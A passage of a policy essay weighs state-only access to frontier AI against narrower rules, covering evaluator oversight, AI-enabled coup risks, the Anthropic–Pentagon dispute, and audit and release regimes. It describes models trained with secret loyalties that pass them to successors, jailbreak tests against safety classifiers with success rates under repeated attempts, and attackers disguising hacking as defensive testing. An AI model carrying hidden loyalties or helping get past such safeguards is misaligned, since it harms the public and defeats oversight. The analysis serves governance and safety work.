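METR's position at Anthropic looks better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about, since its staff can look around. OpenAI's arrangement brings in teams with different methods, which helps if one of them misses something. Both companies still have some control over what an evaluator may reveal, and both granted access voluntarily. A state-only programme could copy either arrangement, but the evaluators would need security clearances, and the agency could classify their findings. An evaluator who disagreed and resigned would risk prison by publishing the evidence.

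### Designs that leave room for oversight

A law could reduce these problems by placing cleared technical staff outside the agencies that use the model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, is a good candidate because the President can't dismiss its head. Its staff would need their own access to the model and to records of how officials had used it, and the right to report to committees without an agency's permission. They should also publish an unclassified summary. Cleared people can inform the public even when they can't repeat what they know. The cleared members of the National Research Council's encryption committee, for example, could assure everyone else that the debate didn't depend on secrets.

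The criteria for restricting a model could be public while the test items stayed secret. Tillipman proposes that civilian officials publish a common method and accredit independent testers, while the NSA supplies information about threats in a confidential annex. A developer could then challenge a decision by asking a second accredited laboratory to repeat the test. The testers would have to replace the secret items regularly, since developers might learn something about them by taking the test.

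Results could come out after a delay. The frontier lag is a natural limit on that delay, because once anyone can download an equivalent model, hiding what the restricted one can do protects very little. For Mythos Preview, the limit would have been about five months. A law could require publication when an equivalent model became available to download or after a year, whichever came first, except for unrepaired flaws. Agencies should also have to publish how many findings they were still withholding, which the government does not do for the software flaws it keeps secret.

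An expiry date would make officials justify the restriction again. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records partly because the law behind the programme was expiring, which forced a vote. But Congress had extended the same law several times before Snowden's leak, when most members knew little about the programme. The cleared auditors would therefore need to report on an AI restriction several months before each vote, with as much of the report public as possible.

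## Would state control reduce concentrated power or increase it?

One fear about state-only access is that a government with sole control of the strongest AI might no longer have to obey the auditors, judges and expiry dates meant to restrain its officials. The opposite fear is that, without state control, a few companies will have the same power and voters will be unable to remove the people who run them.

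### Companies without a mandate

Three American companies lead the field, and the cost of computing keeps most others out. The leading companies' unelected managers decide who may use the strongest models, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

A company's own checks can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out, because the company could not run without its staff.

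Companies are checked by customers, who can switch to a rival, and by governments, which can fine them, break them up or prosecute their executives. A government that misuses AI has no such authority above it, and it already commands the army and the police. The checks on it are elections, courts and a constitution. Whether company or government control is the greater danger therefore depends largely on whether those checks would keep working once a government had frontier AI to itself.

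### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that state control might not reduce concentrated power. Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, discusses the argument in a long AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold buildings and officials to collect taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament but did not stop its members from voting to lift the order.

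AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work itself. Armed drones and robots could replace many soldiers, and other systems could watch the population, plan operations and run government offices. The leader would only have to replace enough people that the rest could no longer stop him by refusing to cooperate.

The builders of an AI system can also shape whom it obeys. Soldiers sent against a crowd disagree with one another, and some have relatives in it, but a thousand drones running copies of the same model would probably all obey or all refuse.

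Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors for such a coup. A head of state could have military systems built to be openly loyal to him personally. A developer, or an insider, could train a secret loyalty into a model, and the model might pass it on when it helped build its successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to a capability that would help it take power.

Exclusive access matters because a single model can do the work of a very large staff. Someone with enough chips could run many thousands of copies as strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Legislators, courts and rival agencies could use similar models to look for signs of a plot and protect their own systems, but without access they would have only their human staff.

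State-only access would create this condition on purpose. Companies also create it whenever they keep a new model to themselves, but a plotter inside a company would still have to defeat the state, whereas one at the top of a government might already have much of the state's support.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to have built-in rules against helping with coups, and want military AI to follow the law instead of a particular person's orders. Independent experts would audit models for secret loyalties. Developers would guard against insiders tampering with training, and would keep records of how staff used the most powerful systems. Several independent bodies would have access to advanced capabilities, so that none has them alone.

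An AI system that obeys only lawful orders would need a way to tell which orders are lawful, and coup leaders often claim legal authority. South Korea's president cited his constitutional power to declare martial law. An AI system would have had to determine within minutes whether he was using that power properly, a question that took the country's Constitutional Court months. The safest rule might be to refuse irreversible actions while the law is in doubt, but commanders will dislike weapons that can be delayed by a constitutional question.

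Another objection is that AI is nowhere near able to replace an army. Robots need factories, fuel and repairs, and the people who supply these could go on strike. That is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is close. It is less reassuring if the restriction is permanent, because a law passed for today's hacking models would still give the government exclusive access when more capable systems arrived. A plotter could also rely on existing soldiers if AI gave him an advantage in surveillance and planning.

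Sharing a dangerous model with more bodies also creates more places it can leak from. The three researchers' argument therefore supports giving access to legislatures, courts and independent auditors more than giving it to the public.

### One project or several

People who favour a single project think it would be safer because it would have no rivals to race. They also point out that every additional project adds another chance of disaster. If each of four independent projects had a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one would be about 19 percent. A single project's risk would be 5 percent, or perhaps less if it could take its time.

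This calculation assumes that merging the projects changes nothing else. But in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though they are unsure how it would affect the race with China. If pooling chips and researchers made the United States faster, a longer lead might let it slow down at dangerous moments. But China might respond by speeding up, and bureaucracy might make the American project slower than the companies it replaced.

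It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. Thieves would have fewer places to attack, but everything worth stealing would be in one place, and foreign spies would know where to look. A government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. When there are several projects, each developer has competitors that can expose its mistakes, and its need for customers pushes it to share what it builds. A single project would have neither competitors nor a need for customers. In the summary that Forethought published, the two researchers call the overall effect of centralising "very unclear" but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather people worked on making either arrangement safer than on making a single project more likely.

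The danger would be greatest if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would then become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. If progress stayed slow enough for rivals to catch up within months, the first project would have far less power over everyone else.

One compromise would be for a single project to do only pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and then hand the model to competing companies to adapt and sell. This would end the race to train ever larger models, at least within the West, and prevent the project from using its monopoly to charge high prices or shape public opinion. Someone would still have to make sure the project wasn't secretly using the model for its own purposes.

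### Howard's objection to restricting access

In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license powerful models. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe, he argued, then restricting it creates the imbalance that people should fear, between those who have the full model and everyone else. He expected people who want power to work hard to get access. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

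His argument applies more strongly to state-only access than to the licences he was criticising, which would have left several companies with powerful models. It also shows that users of a hosted model don't have the same access as its developer, since only the developer can remove the model's safeguards.

But giving everyone the weights would not give everyone equal power. A government or large company can run thousands of copies of Kimi K3, while most people can't afford a server for one. Some capabilities also favour attackers so strongly that equal access would not protect anybody. If many people could make a dangerous virus, a hospital would gain little from being able to make one too. Howard's objection is therefore stronger for general abilities, such as planning and research, than for weapons.

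### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what a government may do when a developer refuses one of its demands. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon had accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

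That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. Although that label would mean treating the company as a danger to national security, he also warned that he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

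Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

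The Pentagon used two laws to apply the label in March, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures within weeks and ruled against the government on 27 August. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see how officials used it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

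Lin did not believe that either. A day after the Pentagon's formal decision, one of its senior officials had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The government won the other case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second label by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This label rested on a broader 2018 law. The majority thought this law let the Pentagon treat it as a risk that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, even if the company meant well. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract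 term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models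 by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Should elected officials decide?

Hegseth argued that the President and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

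This argument is serious because commanders need to know that their tools will work, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another company might set much worse limits, such as refusing to let its model help defend an ally. If a government couldn't do without one developer's model, that developer could in effect set defence policy through its contract terms.

But in this case the elected officials were all in the executive branch, and Congress had not voted to allow either of the uses that Anthropic refused. "Any lawful use" also gives the government a lot of freedom where the law is out of date, which was Amodei's point about surveillance. Congress could permit or ban these uses for every supplier, and then neither the company nor the Pentagon would make the rule. Hegseth's argument also doesn't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for work that has nothing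 to do with the military.

Anthropic could afford to refuse in this dispute because most of its revenue came from other customers. If access were state-only, the government would be Anthropic's only customer, and a refusal could close the company. The government would then have little need for a supply-chain label, or for measures like the June controls, which some observers also saw as punishment.

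Competition among developers helped Anthropic survive its refusal, but it also made the refusal easier for the Pentagon to get around. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

### Who can say no

The arrangements differ in who could refuse an abusive order and how a determined leader might get round the refusal.

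| Who controls the model | Who can refuse | How a leader could get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Several private firms | Each firm, and staff who threaten to leave | Find a firm that will agree, or punish those that won't |
| One government agency | Its director and staff | Replace the director, and use AI to do the staff's work |
| Several branches of government | Legislators, judges and independent auditors | Act before they can respond, or ignore them |
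| Several countries | Each partner government | Seize the machines on the leader's own territory |

Control by a single agency is the weakest safeguard against concentrated power, because the person giving an order can often dismiss the person who refuses it. Private firms are harder for a government to control as long as they have other customers, and courts can protect them, though Anthropic's experience shows that this protection is slow and incomplete. State-only access would take away those other customers, while regulation could limit the companies' power and let them keep those customers.

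Dividing control among branches of government would give more protection, but only if one branch's refusal stopped the model from running. A court order alone would not do that. One technical option is to encrypt the model's weights and split the key, so that the agency could not load the model without, for example, an official appointed by Congress. Britain and the United States had a similar arrangement from 1959 to 1963, when American nuclear missiles hosted in Britain could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key.

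Splitting the key among several partners works less well for AI than for missiles, because a missile is launched once while a model runs all day. After the partners have unlocked the model's weights, whoever controls the computers might copy them. An international project could spread the computers over several countries, but then more sites would need protection from theft. Voting rules are also a problem, because requiring every member's consent could let any one of them paralyse the project, while giving the United States a majority of votes would leave its allies without a veto.

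Every extra approval also takes time, and an agency defending a power grid from an attack may have only minutes. A sensible design would require joint approval only for rare and dangerous steps, such as retraining the model, changing whose orders it follows or giving one office a very large share of the computing power. Officials could then use the model for everyday work without asking anyone, but could not secretly make it obey only them.

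## Could narrower rules give the same protection for less?

For software flaws, narrower rules could probably prevent most of the harm that state-only access would prevent, with a small fraction of the drawbacks. They would require developers to block certain requests, check certain customers or hold a model back until a set date. Each rule has gaps that a determined attacker can find, so the rules work much better in combination. They are poor protection against a capability that could cause a catastrophe if one person misused it once.

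### Blocking dangerous requests

Developers can block requests with classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers. In February 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a test of this method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited outsiders to try to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on this, and none found a single technique that worked on all ten.

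That version also refused too many harmless questions, so the researchers built a milder one and attacked it with 10,000 computer-generated prompts. Of these, 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent against the same model without classifiers. The milder classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but required about 24 percent more computing.

A 4.4 percent failure rate is low for one attempt but high for an attacker who can keep trying:

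chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^attempts

After 50 attempts, the chance is almost 90 percent. If the developer closed an account after three blocked attempts, the chance would be about 13 percent per account. The formula is crude, because attackers learn from their failures and some of their ideas never work. But it shows why a developer has to monitor accounts as well as single requests, and make it hard for a banned user to open another account.

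Hacking is harder to filter than biology. Few ordinary customers need help with a pathogen, so a strict biology filter inconveniences hardly anyone, but programmers look for flaws in their own code every day. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #173* that nobody can separate offensive from defensive coding precisely enough, so a filter must either let similar requests through or take away much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 partly supports his view, since it stopped Amazon's technique but also blocked harmless work more often.

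Attackers can also lie about their purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group passed off its attacks as defensive security testing and used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. It broke into a few of them. A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch this, because an honest tester would make the same requests.

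Filters offer no protection against someone who has the weights and can remove them. They may do little even when left in place. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Checking customers

A developer that knows its customers can loosen the filter for a security firm and keep it strict for everyone else, an arrangement called trusted access. Identity checks like those Microsoft proposes would also make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name.

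Identity checks on customers would work best against criminals with little skill or money, who may soon be the most numerous attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt at a simulated company break-in cost about £65 with an early 2026 model. Someone with that budget would struggle to obtain a convincing false identity, but a foreign intelligence service could get around the checks by setting up a front company or taking over a verified customer's account.

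The criteria for trusted access should be public, so that a small hospital's security contractor can find out what it needs to qualify. They could include a genuine defensive purpose, secure computers, records of how staff use the model and a named person responsible for the account. Applicants should get a decision by a deadline and be able to appeal. Without such rules, access tends to go to organisations with contacts. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, relays Neil Chilson's warning that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. He adds that they invite corruption and make planning impossible.

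Project Glasswing showed that vetted users can find thousands of flaws, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often vetted customers misuse a model or lose control of an account. The one prominent case, the suspected leak of Mythos 5, remains unproven. Governments could require developers to report how many applicants they accept, refuse and later ban. Those figures would be easy to collect and would help settle whether private users are riskier than agencies.

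### Release in stages

Staged release gives a model to testers and defenders first, then to more organisations, then to the public. The early users fix what vulnerabilities they can before attackers get the same tool. If the developer or the government sets the public release date in advance, everyone else can plan for it, and officials can't turn a short delay into a permanent restriction by doing nothing.

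The restrictions of June 2026 had no such date. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He thought this would be ruinous. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he explained that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. He also doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

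Ball predicted that the government's approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Officials relaxed the restrictions within days, so his prediction was never tested. But by his reasoning, a short delay is better than a long one, and a fixed delay of, say, 30 days, which a developer can budget for, is better than an open-ended one.

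His other objection, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, is that people learn how to make AI safe only through real-world experience. A first stage with vetted users provides some of that experience but can't provide all of it, because those users have promised to behave and have little reason to attack the safeguards.

With a fixed date, attackers would get the model on schedule even if half the hospitals had not installed their updates. But the date would no longer be fixed if officials could postpone it whenever they liked. A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension, with written reasons that the developer can challenge in court. The first stage should also be no longer than the frontier lag, which was about five months for Mythos Preview.

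### Tests that can stop a release

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight, eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the main difference is that the government could block or reverse a deployment under Anthropic's plan, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model.

The plan from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for dangers from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. At least one outside evaluator would check their conclusions and publish a review. A government agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict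 a model already in use. To limit abuse, the agency could act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own opinion of the danger.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The rules' revenue and spending thresholds weaken that accusation because they exempt small competitors.

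A more detailed version appeared in October, when Politico published a confidential 37-page draft bill. The text never names Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

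The court could agree only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

This standard would be hard to meet. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would almost certainly have fallen short, since weaker models on general sale could do the same things. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and is not known to have caused close to $1 billion of damage. WannaCry did cause damage on that scale, but officials would have had to show a judge that it was coming. A model that helped criminals commit thousands of small thefts might never meet the standard.

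Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department itself suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that under the draft the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

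Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. States would lose the power to set their own stricter testing or reporting rules. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated research.

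Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He said the harm threshold came from California law, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply, which also says that the bill would not replace export controls. If so, the Commerce Department could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one in June.

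Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could be permanent. He accepts that officials might abuse this power. Under a compromise in Anthropic's June plan, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That seems better than either the October draft or the June letter. A developer wrongly shut down would lose days or weeks of sales, a tolerable loss if officials have to produce their evidence quickly.

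### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that make AI models instead of the individual models. It argues that a law based on how much computing a model took to train can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it spent more time reasoning about each question. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that a California bill had just proposed.

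Computing is also hard to count. Developers restart failed training runs and train models on text that other models wrote, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the law's coverage on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing, a test that perhaps five to ten American firms would meet.

A rule for companies, unlike a rule that starts at release, can cover the models they use internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector could ask how a company isolates its experiments and who can switch off an alarm. But a small firm could build something dangerous while staying below the spending threshold, by using distillation or a better training method. The rule may not cover foreign developers at all.

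Ball has proposed two versions of private inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a voluntary one. The government would license several competing private bodies, each with its own approach to certifying developers. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its model. This protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also reduces victims' chance of compensation and the developer's incentive to do more than the certificate requires.

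Under his June 2026 version, federal law would require large developers to publish safety plans, as some states already do. The government would certify private auditors, much as it does accountants, to check whether each company follows its own plan and to examine how it controls AI that helps build its successors. A company could still pass the audit by writing an undemanding plan, so the law would need to set minimum requirements for the plans.

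Finding the auditors may be harder. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, estimates that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit a lab instead of working in one. Ball himself was about to join OpenAI. In its June plan, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a shared industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment would answer Bullock's objection, because an auditor would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency.

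Narrower rules have better political prospects than a government monopoly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The laws that passed may therefore have changed little.

### One capability, four regimes

Suppose a new model is much better than Mythos at finding software flaws. A state-only rule could withdraw the whole model from private customers, at great expense. Or it could reserve only the hacking ability for governments and let the public use the rest, but then it would rely on the same imperfect filters as a public release.

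Official testing costs little by comparison. IAPP reports that a bipartisan draft House bill would give CAISI $100 million a year. The table assumes that the developer hosts the model under every regime.

| | State-only access | Public model with filters, full skill for vetted users | Defenders first, public on a fixed date | Compulsory tests and a power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Most attacks until others catch up, but much private code stays unexamined | Most casual misuse; skilled attackers may get through | Attacks on software that defenders repair in time | Release of a model with plainly inadequate safeguards |
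| Delay to users | Until the law changes | None for ordinary work; days or weeks for vetting | Up to about five months | Perhaps a month |
| Public cost | $18–120 billion a year if whole models leave the market | Small; developers and customers pay for most checks | Small, plus any help for volunteer maintainers | About $100 million a year |
| Openness to abuse | Agencies can hoard flaws in secret | Developers can favour large customers | Officials can favour friends in the first stage | Officials can threaten a company they dislike |
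| Ease of reversal | Hard; agencies would want to keep their advantage | Easy; the developer can change a filter the same day | Automatic | Fairly easy, if orders lapse without a court's approval |

The three alternatives address different problems, so a government could combine them. It could test the model, give defenders a few months to use its full hacking capabilities, and then release a filtered version while vetted users kept the full one. Some attacks would still succeed. But victims can usually recover from a break-in, and far more potential victims would have repaired their systems beforehand than if they were waiting for an agency.

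Open-weight models would still catch up eventually, whichever column of the table a government chose.

### When the alternatives are not enough

Relying on vetting and filters makes sense only if society can survive some failures. That may not be true of a model that could guide a beginner through making a virus capable of killing millions. If 10,000 vetted scientists had access to such a model, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 63 percent. With 200 users, it would be about 2 percent.

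Cutting the number of users produces all of that improvement. Two hundred scientists at licensed vaccine laboratories would be as safe as 200 officials if both groups were equally reliable. To justify state-only access, the government would have to show that its own people were more reliable, or that no private laboratory needed the model to develop a defence. Even a 2 percent chance of failure each year adds up to about 18 percent over ten years. If one failure would kill millions, there is a serious argument that the developer should delete the model so that nobody has it.

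If a government had a good reason to keep such a model, a last-resort rule would need to be much narrower than the proposals to move frontier AI into national laboratories. It should name one capability and be based on tests showing that filters fail. It also has to cover the developer's own copies. Agencies should hold the model on isolated machines and require at least two people to approve each use. Outside auditors should be able to inspect the model and the records.

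The law should also require agencies to share any vaccine, repair or warning the model produces, since the public gives up access in exchange for protection. An emergency order could start the restriction, but the restriction should end within weeks unless a court confirms it, and within a year unless Congress votes to renew it. Before each vote, officials should have to explain why a licensed laboratory still could not do the work safely and why the state still needs the model.
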